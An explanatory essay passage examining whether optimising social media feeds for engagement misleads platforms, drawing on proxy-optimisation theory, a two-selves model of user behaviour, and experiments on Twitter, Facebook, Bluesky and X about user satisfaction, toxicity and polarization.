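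It is an open question whether the errors in a real feed are heavy-tailed. A ranking score built from probabilities has a ceiling, since no probability exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues mention a bounded score as one way to prevent the failure they describe, but note that a distribution with a ceiling can still behave like a heavy-tailed one below it. The success metric has no ceiling, because one post can collect any number of comments and reshares. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users creates heavy tails. This is a plausible conjecture, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

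### A user whose tastes change

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the feedback problem with a small simulation. Each piece of content is a number, which could represent how political a post is. The user has a fixed underlying preference of 0.2. After each item, the user tells the recommender whether they would have liked a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves the next item in that direction, in steps that shrink over time.

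The user answers honestly, but past consumption biases the answers. The user's taste at any moment is a weighted average of the underlying preference and everything they have consumed so far:

current taste = (α × underlying preference + sum of past items) / (α + number of past items)

The weight α measures how firmly the user holds on to the underlying preference. If α is 50, ten items barely change the user's taste. If α is 5, they count for twice as much as the underlying preference. In each round, the user is more satisfied the closer the item is to their current taste.

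The designers in this example have to choose the recommender's step size. They test 100,000 step sizes on a simulated user with α = 50 and measure total satisfaction over 100 rounds. The real user has α = 5, so the tests underestimate how quickly content changes taste. Test results and real satisfaction still have a correlation of 0.8, but the step size with the best test result, 61,099 points, gives the real user only 986 points. Another step size would have given the real user 56,539.

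The size of that gap is not very informative. A single perfect match earns 100,000 points in this model, so a few near-perfect matches can dominate the totals, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice. The model's measure of satisfaction is also lenient, because it counts users as satisfied when content matches their current taste, even if the recommender has moved that taste far from where it began.

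Unlike the pile-on example, the simulation shows a failure in which nobody misbehaves. It has no creators, and its user never lies. The recommender fails because its designers tested it on a user who responds differently from the one it will change. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes a similar loop on real platforms, where recommendations influence behaviour and that behaviour becomes the next round of training data. The paper argues that quick emotional reactions gain the most from this loop because they are easier to predict than considered ones. An A/B test is better than a test on old data because it uses live users, but a two-week test will miss a change in taste that takes a year.

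### What the metric leaves out

So far we have treated the metric as the goal plus an error. A metric can also fail by leaving out part of what matters, even if it measures the rest perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case, with a content recommender as its worked example.

The designer of the recommender cares about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Overall utility is their sum, A + B + C + D. This mixes the company's goal with those of users and society, so it represents a designer who cares about all of them. Attention and screen space are limited, which the model expresses as a budget:

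A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the one before. Spreading the budget evenly is therefore best, and gives 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. So the designer gives the recommender a metric that contains only A and B. The recommender scores highest on that metric with about 7.07 each for A and B and nothing for diversity (C) or well-being (D), because moving any budget from C or D to A or B would raise the score. Utility is then about 14.1.

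Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a chronological or random feed, with high diversity and well-being. The table shows one path that optimisation could take from there, using invented starting values of 1 for A and B and 7 for C and D, and assuming that attributes can't fall below 0.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Metric (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
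| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising A and B from 1 to 3 adds 4 to the metric and lowers diversity and well-being by only about 1.2 combined. Once A and B each pass 5, the losses outweigh the gains. In the last row, the metric gains 0.14 while diversity and well-being lose their final 2 units. Because the metric rises in every row, a team that watches only A and B would see success throughout, although only the early rows are real improvements.

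The designer loses more when the metric omits more. Optimising a metric that left out only one attribute would leave the designer with a utility of about 17.3, and optimising revenue alone would leave a utility of 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much more general result. Under their conditions, optimising any fixed metric that omits something eventually drives utility below any given level, whichever attributes the metric includes and whichever algorithm optimises it. The conditions are demanding: utility must rise with every attribute, and every attribute must use up some of a shared budget. Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. The optimiser must keep going until it has done as well on the metric as it can, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. In the table, the loss stops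 at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't go below 0.

The shared budget is the assumption most open to doubt for social media. Places at the top of a feed are limited, so a quarrel that takes one pushes another post down. But some changes improve several things at once. For example, removing duplicate posts may increase both engagement and the variety of content users see. The theorem applies once a platform has used up such improvements and has to trade one good thing for another. Facebook had been tuning its feed for years by 2018, so it may well have been near that point, but nobody can tell from the model whether it was.

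### When a proxy holds up

These results also suggest that one way a platform can rely on an imperfect metric is to optimise it weakly. In the pile-on example, a platform that picked posts at random from all those scoring above 3 would get an average true value of 1.7, while one that required a score above 6 would get almost nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, Goldilocks' Law: however little information designers can convey about the goal, some proxy improves on the present situation, provided that the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. Big platforms, however, optimise their metrics strongly, as TikTok's pursuit of tiny gains in engagement shows.

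Optimising a proxy also works better when its error has a light tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the theory as saying that optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. A platform can lighten the error's tail by changing what it counts. If it counts only the first fifty comments on a post, a pile-on of 5,000 comments scores no higher than a lively discussion of fifty.

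The result depends on how the error relates to the true value, as well as on the error's tail. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur with low true values, and the goal falls towards its minimum as optimisation proceeds. Among heavy-tailed errors, those with lighter tails make it fall faster. So a platform also needs to know whether it most overestimates the value of its worst posts.

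A proxy is safer if improving it doesn't take resources away from anything important that it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute constant, gains on a suitably chosen metric are real gains. They add that this is hard to arrange when nobody has a complete list of what the metric omits. Holding those attributes constant can also prevent improvement. From the starting point in the table, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 would leave no budget to improve anything else, and utility would stay at 16.

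The other remedy is to correct the metric often. At each check, people choose the attributes where improvement currently adds the most value for the resources used, and the recommender pursues those until the next check. In the table, that means raising A and B until they reach 5, and then stopping. The guarantee holds only if the recommender doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly compared with how often people check. Somebody must also notice that diversity and well-being are falling, even though they were left out because they are hard to measure. An occasional survey may be enough for this, even if it is far too slow and expensive to use for ranking posts.

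In these checks, averages can hide groups of users for whom the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the goal. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for assessing proxy metrics in A/B tests, looks for such groups. For instance, more comments might go with greater satisfaction among most users but less among teenagers.

Engagement ranking clearly has trouble meeting at least two of these conditions, because the big platforms optimise hard and a feed has a limited number of good positions. Facebook did check its metric with surveys, but kept it despite the poor results of 2018.

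### How far "any" goes

Backstrom's "any" is too broad if taken literally. For a chess program that maximises its wins, the metric is the goal, so there is no gap to exploit. Gaps appear when the metric is a proxy for something else, as every feed's metric is for the goals of users and society.

The theory supports a weak version of the claim, that an inexact proxy will overrate some items and will tend to overrate the ones it ranks highest. This is premise 2 of the reconstructed argument, and it holds very widely. But overrating need not do harm, as the benign case shows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses the four mechanisms in a broader analysis of AI risk, also points out that these mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

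Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem comes closest to showing that optimising any proxy is harmful, since it covers every metric that leaves out part of the goal. But it describes the result of optimising a fixed metric to completion, and a platform can stop earlier or change the metric. The theorem also doesn't involve exploitation, and in its recommender example the feed is ruined even though no publishers or spammers are gaming the metric.

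Premise 3, that somebody will find the gaps and use them, has less support. Manheim and Garrabrant explain how outsiders can exploit a metric, but whether they will do so depends on what they would gain and what they would have to give up. That question needs to be studied with models of competing creators and evidence about real ones.

The theory is most useful on premise 4, because it suggests when an integrity team can compensate for a bad metric. Suppose a team catches nine out of ten pile-ons before they reach anyone's feed. In a moderately selective feed, which shows only posts that score above 4, this nearly solves the problem. The average true value of those posts rises from 1.5 to 2.1, and it would be 2.2 without any pile-ons. In a very selective feed, which shows only posts that score above 6, the same work raises the average from 0.04 to only 0.3, when it would be 3.2 without pile-ons.

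## Whether engagement shows what users want

How much users lose from a feed optimised for engagement depends on how closely engagement matches what they want. Economists have a standard reason to expect a close match. They infer what people want from what they do, an approach called revealed preference, and they generally trust actions more than words. If someone claims to love opera but watches football every evening, they are more likely to watch football than opera tomorrow.

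Clicks and viewing time provide a great deal of evidence about what users want. A user who scrolls for half an hour makes hundreds of small choices about what to skip, open or read to the end. These choices are also harder to fake than survey answers, because watching a ten-minute video takes ten minutes, while telling a survey that you would like more science documentaries takes almost no effort.

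People also spend more time on feeds ranked by engagement. Usage fell wherever Facebook switched ranking off. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's internal A/B tests showed its ranked feed kept people on the platform longer than a chronological one. Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, so those who stayed with the ranked one seem to have preferred it, although many people never change a default setting.

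The alternative is to ask people what they want. Their answers, called stated preferences, can differ from what their behaviour suggests. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest, still eating, hopes that somebody will take it away. The host could more safely draw that conclusion if the guest had eaten a bowl of salad.

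Users may also react to a post without wanting more like it. One young adult interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and was then flooded with similar posts they didn't want.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the chips example into a mathematical model. They assume the platform wants to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed. A well-meaning volunteer who wrote a browser add-on to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if they could observe only engagement.

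The user in the model has two selves. If the impulsive self likes the post on the screen, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay by weighing the value of staying against whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app.

Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
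- W is the value of the time a post takes up, which the user could have spent elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted posts. So, as long as the user visits at all,

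expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Both formulas contain the term p/(1 − p), which adds to the number of posts viewed but subtracts from their value. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five posts and gains one unit from each. The table shows what happens as the platform picks increasingly moreish posts of the same quality.

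| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Unwanted posts | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement doubles between the first row and the fifth, while the user's benefit disappears. In the last row, a visit would last 14 posts and leave the user 4 units worse off, so the reflective self stays away. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quit.

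If the platform instead finds posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 with no moreishness, the user again views ten posts, but the visit is worth 10 units. An engineer who measured only session length would see the same result from both changes and couldn't tell that one had doubled the user's benefit and the other had reduced it to zero.

Moreish content isn't always bad for users. A funny video may hook the impulsive self and also please the reflective one. If the average value of a post in the example rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, the user does best at a moreishness of 0.5, with six posts worth 6 units. Up to that point, higher engagement means a happier user. But a platform that maximises engagement will raise moreishness to almost 0.9, where the user views 13 or 14 posts and gains nothing.

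Engagement can mislead even if the user has no impulsive self. Someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos when a single short one would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed that maximises engagement is not the best one for the user, it either contains more moreish content than the best one or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable content. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

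A platform could check whether long sessions go with fewer people visiting, a sign that the content may be moreish. Facebook watched its number of daily users closely, which is a partial safeguard. But in the model, people stop visiting only once a visit is worth nothing to them, so daily use would fall if the feed became worthless but not if it lost half its value.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking users after a session how satisfied they are. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also ask users how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they actually spend. The user in the third row of the table would say they want to view five posts but would view eight.

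### What users say about the posts they get

The model shows that more time can mean less value, but not whether it does on any real platform. To find out, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and asked them about their own feeds in February 2023 (the final version of the study appeared in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed without showing them the tweets. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

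Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, described how it made them feel and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set matters because people choose whom to follow. Earlier research had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could mean people follow emotional accounts.

The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores in the chronological feed vary. Psychologists commonly call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

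| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users therefore liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall. This counts against the view that engagement ranking fills feeds with posts nobody wants. But the gain is very small for a system that Twitter had spent years improving, especially since the chronological feed isn't designed to predict what users want.

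With political tweets, however, users preferred the ones in their chronological feed to the ones that ranking had picked, and ranking increased anger far more than any other emotion, by 0.75 standard deviations. Since ranking did slightly better overall, it presumably did better on other subjects. The same formula may have worked well for someone who uses Twitter for knitting patterns while showing other users political tweets they would rather not have seen.

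The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets one by one is unlike ordinary scrolling. Ranking also influences whom people follow and what people post, so the chronological feed didn't purely reflect users' own choices. The audit studied Twitter in early 2023, and X has since rebuilt its ranking, so today's feed could do better or worse.

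Kim and colleagues studied a similar gap in news among Americans aged 18 to 24. In a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted each type in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them any more than with unreliable ones.

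Twenty participants then did an interview in which each picked one of three invented characters, such as a young conservative, and arranged a feed for that character from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

The study's design makes this result hard to generalise. The researchers excluded the four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap, not how common it is. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. People counted as showing a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that type one coin or fewer, although an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

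The engagement feed in the interviews wasn't personalised, unlike the feeds of the big platforms. The participants were also choosing for someone else, after being asked which values should guide the feed. People may well choose more worthwhile reading for a stranger than for themselves. Even so, four of the 20 participants produced feeds similar to the engagement feed. Two of them were deliberately thinking like a social media company, and the other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust.

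So these interviews show more about what young adults think a good news feed should contain than about whether their own feeds disappoint them. The Twitter audit is better evidence on the second question because its participants judged posts from their own feeds.

### Unpleasant posts that hold attention

If engagement doesn't reliably measure a feed's value to users, removing something unpleasant from the feed might make people use it less without making them worse off. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would use it less, with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. Roughly half saw all posts and comments as usual. For the others, a browser extension hid those that software rated as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a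 discussion.

The researchers hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks, in the summer of 2022 according to one researcher's summary in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. This removed about 7% of posts and comments and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Time on Facebook fell by about 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and users saw 27% fewer Facebook ads. The effects on Twitter and YouTube were weaker.

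Hiding toxic posts led people to open the comments under posts 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. But the researchers found no strong evidence of a change in likes and other public reactions. People seem to read nasty arguments that they wouldn't publicly endorse. A private click may therefore be weaker evidence of approval than a like, though a platform that sells advertising can profit from both.

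Users didn't save any time overall, because they spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. A survey at the end found no significant effect on well-being, but only about half of the participants answered it, so it could easily have missed one.

The researchers studied welfare more closely in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Each person transcribed two posts as practice for a possible paid job transcribing 100 more. The second post was either toxic or milder. Some people saw a post expressing hatred of Black people or, in the milder version, of Mondays. Others saw a crude insult or, in the milder version, a polite statement that the reader was misguided. Everyone could click to see the comments, and clicking did not affect their pay.

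Those who got a toxic version were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an increase of 18% relative to the average. The participants then named the pay they would want for transcribing 100 similar posts. People who saw the hateful post asked for $0.62 more on average, while the crude insult made no difference. If clicking showed that people wanted to read such posts, they should have asked for less after seeing either one.

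The result for the hateful post is weak, because it is no longer statistically significant if the researchers leave out either the pilot study or anyone who failed a comprehension question. Participants also found the hateful post less entertaining than its mild version but the crude insult more entertaining than the polite one, so whether people enjoy toxicity depends on the kind. In the abstract of their 2025 draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned", but they no longer mention welfare in the abstract as revised in May 2026.

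*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) explains how a platform could gain from posts that make users worse off. Suppose a user hates seeing insults but can't resist reading the replies once one appears. The insult makes the user enjoy the platform less but spend more time on it, and a platform funded by advertising can sell that time. A platform funded by subscriptions would have less reason to show the insult, because users would pay less for a worse service, at least if they weren't staying only because their friends were there.

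*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 664 people, found however that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks made people's mental health worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause wasn't simply seeing fewer posts.

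The researchers' best explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A cousin's angry post may be unpleasant, but you can learn from it what your family is arguing about. Hiding toxic posts did more harm to people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts, which fits this explanation.

If the explanation is right, some engagement with unpleasant posts reflects a real need that a question such as "Do you want to see posts like this?" could miss. This is surprising support for revealed preference, though it comes from a single working paper. The experiment doesn't show that platforms should give angry posts extra prominence, because it compared ordinary feeds with feeds that had almost no toxic posts. A feed could include angry posts without putting them at the top.

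### Can people say what they want?

The evidence against engagement relies heavily on surveys, in which people may give answers that make them look good. For example, someone who wants to watch politicians lose their tempers may be slightly embarrassed to admit it, and tell a researcher that they want accurate, balanced news instead. Kim and colleagues used invented characters partly to avoid this problem, but their participants were then choosing for someone else.

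However, flattery probably doesn't explain the results on Twitter. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person rated as most wanted, out of the 20 or so collected. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than the ranked feed, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards their opponents.

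Participants who were trying to look open-minded would be unlikely to answer this way. Their answers look more like honest preferences, which aren't always admirable. A feed built on what people say they want could therefore show them more political content they agree with, which might harm society even if users were happier. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues did include both political sides in their feeds, but they were choosing for others from a collection that the researchers had balanced.

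Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks. Nobody could rate every post they see, and what people want varies from day to day. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to check whether engagement is a good guide for a given kind of content. Some platforms have also used survey answers to rank content.

It is also debatable whether the reflective self should have the final say. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that its preferences are the user's real ones. That seems reasonable for potato chips, but a tired nurse who watches an hour of silly videos after a night shift may have spent the hour well, even if she would say in a survey that she ought to have read a book. Survey answers aren't automatically right when they conflict with behaviour.

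### How badly engagement serves users

Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, so it is too strong to say that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want. People who keep opening an app probably get something from it, as they do in the model, where anyone who expects a visit to waste their time stays away.

But users can benefit from a feed and still be much worse off than they would have been with a better one. None of these studies measures that loss. Comparisons with the third Twitter feed can't measure it, because Milli and colleagues built that feed from the tweets participants had rated highest, so it was bound to score well on the same ratings. Nobody in the study used the feed for a month and then said whether they wanted to keep it.

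Other evidence suggests that much of the time people spend on social media is worth little to them. In an experiment that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues use as a benchmark for their 2022 results, users cut their social media time by 56 minutes a day when paid $2.50 per hour saved. This is also a revealed preference, and it suggests that extra minutes in an A/B test are not always a gain for the user. In another experiment, people who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reported slightly better well-being (0.09 standard deviations).

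The case that engagement misleads is strongest for political and hostile posts. People click on or linger over such posts while saying they don't want them, and the pay experiment gives no sign that they secretly value them. Facebook's decision to reduce the weight of predicted comments and shares for political posts fits this evidence quite well. There is much less reason to think that engagement misleads for hobbies, sport or pictures of friends' children, though a feed of videos that are hard to stop watching could be an exception.

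A platform can misread its users in this way even when nobody exploits the system. An integrity team can remove the worst insults, but it can't learn from engagement data alone which remaining posts people are glad they saw.

Averages may also hide large differences between users. In the 2022 experiment, hiding toxic posts reduced engagement most among people who had been seeing the most of them. These people may have enjoyed arguments, or they may have kept reading while wishing they could stop. The time they spent on Facebook would look the same in either case.

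## Whether engagement ranking harms society

A feed can please everyone who uses it and still harm other people. Suppose a man enjoys a false rumour that his town's polling station has closed, and shares it. His neighbour, who has never had a Facebook account, hears it in a shop and doesn't vote. The man got what he wanted from his feed, so the rumour would count as a success even on a perfect measure of his satisfaction. Economists call this kind of harm to a third party an externality.

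Conversely, a dull but accurate post about a new voting rule may be worth showing to thousands of people even if most of them would rather see something else.

### What researchers measure

Nobody can measure the health of public debate directly, so researchers rely on proxies, as platforms do. A common one is affective polarization, or dislike of the other party and its supporters, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a survey question that asks how warmly someone feels towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. This dislike matters partly because it might make people less willing to accept an election defeat, which the thermometer doesn't measure. A platform could also raise the scores in a harmful way, such as by hiding news of a real scandal.

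Researchers usually measure exposure to falsehood by rating sources, because they can't check millions of posts. This method counts an accurate weather forecast from an unreliable site as untrustworthy and misses a false rumour from a trusted relative. Software that detects toxic posts scores their wording, although a polite lie about an election may do more harm than a swear word. Tests of political knowledge measure recall of recent news, which people can have without understanding the issues.

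### What ranking adds to a feed

During the 2020 US election, Meta researchers and outside academics ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months while the others kept the usual ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

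The volunteers were heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

Chronological order also changed what users saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Which feed someone would prefer therefore depends on whether they care more about a polite public debate or a well-informed one.

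Facebook's ranked feed showed people a larger share of content from both like-minded and opposing sources than the chronological feed did, and a smaller share from the moderate sources in between. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the content in the ranked feed and 48.1% in the chronological one, while opposing sources supplied 20.7% and 18.7%.

However, a chronological feed is a poor comparison on Facebook because it includes every post from every page and group a user follows. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that it isn't a reasonable alternative to ranking there. That engagement ranking shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed is therefore only weak evidence in favour of ranking.

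It is also unclear how much of that advantage came from ranking on engagement. During the experiment, Facebook made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the ranked feed partway through the comparison and that Guess and colleagues didn't report them. Bagchi and colleagues also found, in a separate dataset from Meta, that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

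We can roughly estimate how much the emergency measures affected the comparison between feeds. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, or about 59 posts for every 100 in the chronological one. If the measures had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed, it would have shown about 78 without them. The ranked feed would still have shown fewer than the chronological one, but by 22 posts instead of 41. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures seem to have taken effect only in November, partway through the experiment. It could also be larger, because false stories may have been surging at the time. The estimate is also uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

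The emergency measures were integrity work, so if they caused the drop, that supports Backstrom's view that such work can reduce harm. It would also mean that engagement ranking looked better in this experiment than it would have without the measures.

An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, avoided this problem because the researchers wrote the ranking rules themselves. William Brady of Northwestern University led the study, which appeared in Nature in May 2026. According to the university's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity",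 favoured constructive posts and gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly.

The researchers analysed about 20 million posts. Compared with chronological order, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

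Ranking on X also favours politics, though by much less. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in the chronological feed and in the ranked feed in 2023. Political posts made up 46.5% of the chronological feed and 50.2% of the ranked one. Ranking made a bigger difference to who wrote the posts. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

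On Facebook in 2020, by contrast, ranking reduced political content, which made up about 13.5% of what participants saw. Switching to chronological order raised it by 15.2%. The effect of engagement ranking on society therefore depends on each platform's weights, the posts available and any demotions the platform applies.

### Feelings towards the other party

Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in affective polarization (dislike of political opponents) between Facebook and Instagram users with ranked feeds and those with chronological feeds. They also found no significant difference in political knowledge or voter turnout.

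In a companion experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. This was worth testing because Facebook's own researchers had found, as Hagey and Horwitz reported, that misinformation and toxicity were especially common among reshares. According to Iyer, people without reshares saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but disliked the other party just as much. They also knew less about the news, evidently because reshares carry true news as well as false, but this effect disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to represent Facebook users in general.

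*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) did find that directly changing how many hostile political posts people saw affected their feelings. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

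The study lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. The researchers compared each group with a control group whose feeds they left alone. All outcomes in the table are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of fewer hostile posts | Effect of more hostile posts |
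|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth are only just statistically significant. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The two experiments point in opposite directions, as they should, which is reassuring. But their effects are about the same size, which is a little odd because one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the other saw only 23% more. The changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the study, so they were probably short-lived.

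Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The reordering had no measurable effect on likes, reposts or time spent, although a larger study might detect a small one.

This experiment tested hostile posts rather than engagement ranking, which may not favour hostility itself. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, engagement ranking would promote hostile posts mainly because they are political. However, the 2023 Twitter audit found more partisan hostility in ranked feeds than in chronological ones, so other parts of the ranking may also favour hostility.

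On Bluesky, the engagement feed led users to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party, and to underestimate how inappropriate others found toxic posts. This could matter even if nobody's own feelings changed, since someone who thinks that everybody tolerates insults is less likely to object to one. But the feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared during the eight weeks.

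### Opinions that outlast the ranked feed

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether X's ranking changed political opinions. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could turn ranking off for some people and on for others, and compare each group with similar people who kept their old setting.

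The table gives the effects in percentage points. All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
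| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The last row suggests why turning ranking off did so little. X's ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, and anyone who followed those activists would still see their posts in a chronological feed. Among people who had started out without ranking, the researchers found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of those who had since switched to the ranked feed than in the feeds of those who hadn't. Turning ranking off doesn't remove the many accounts that someone will have followed over years of using a ranked feed.

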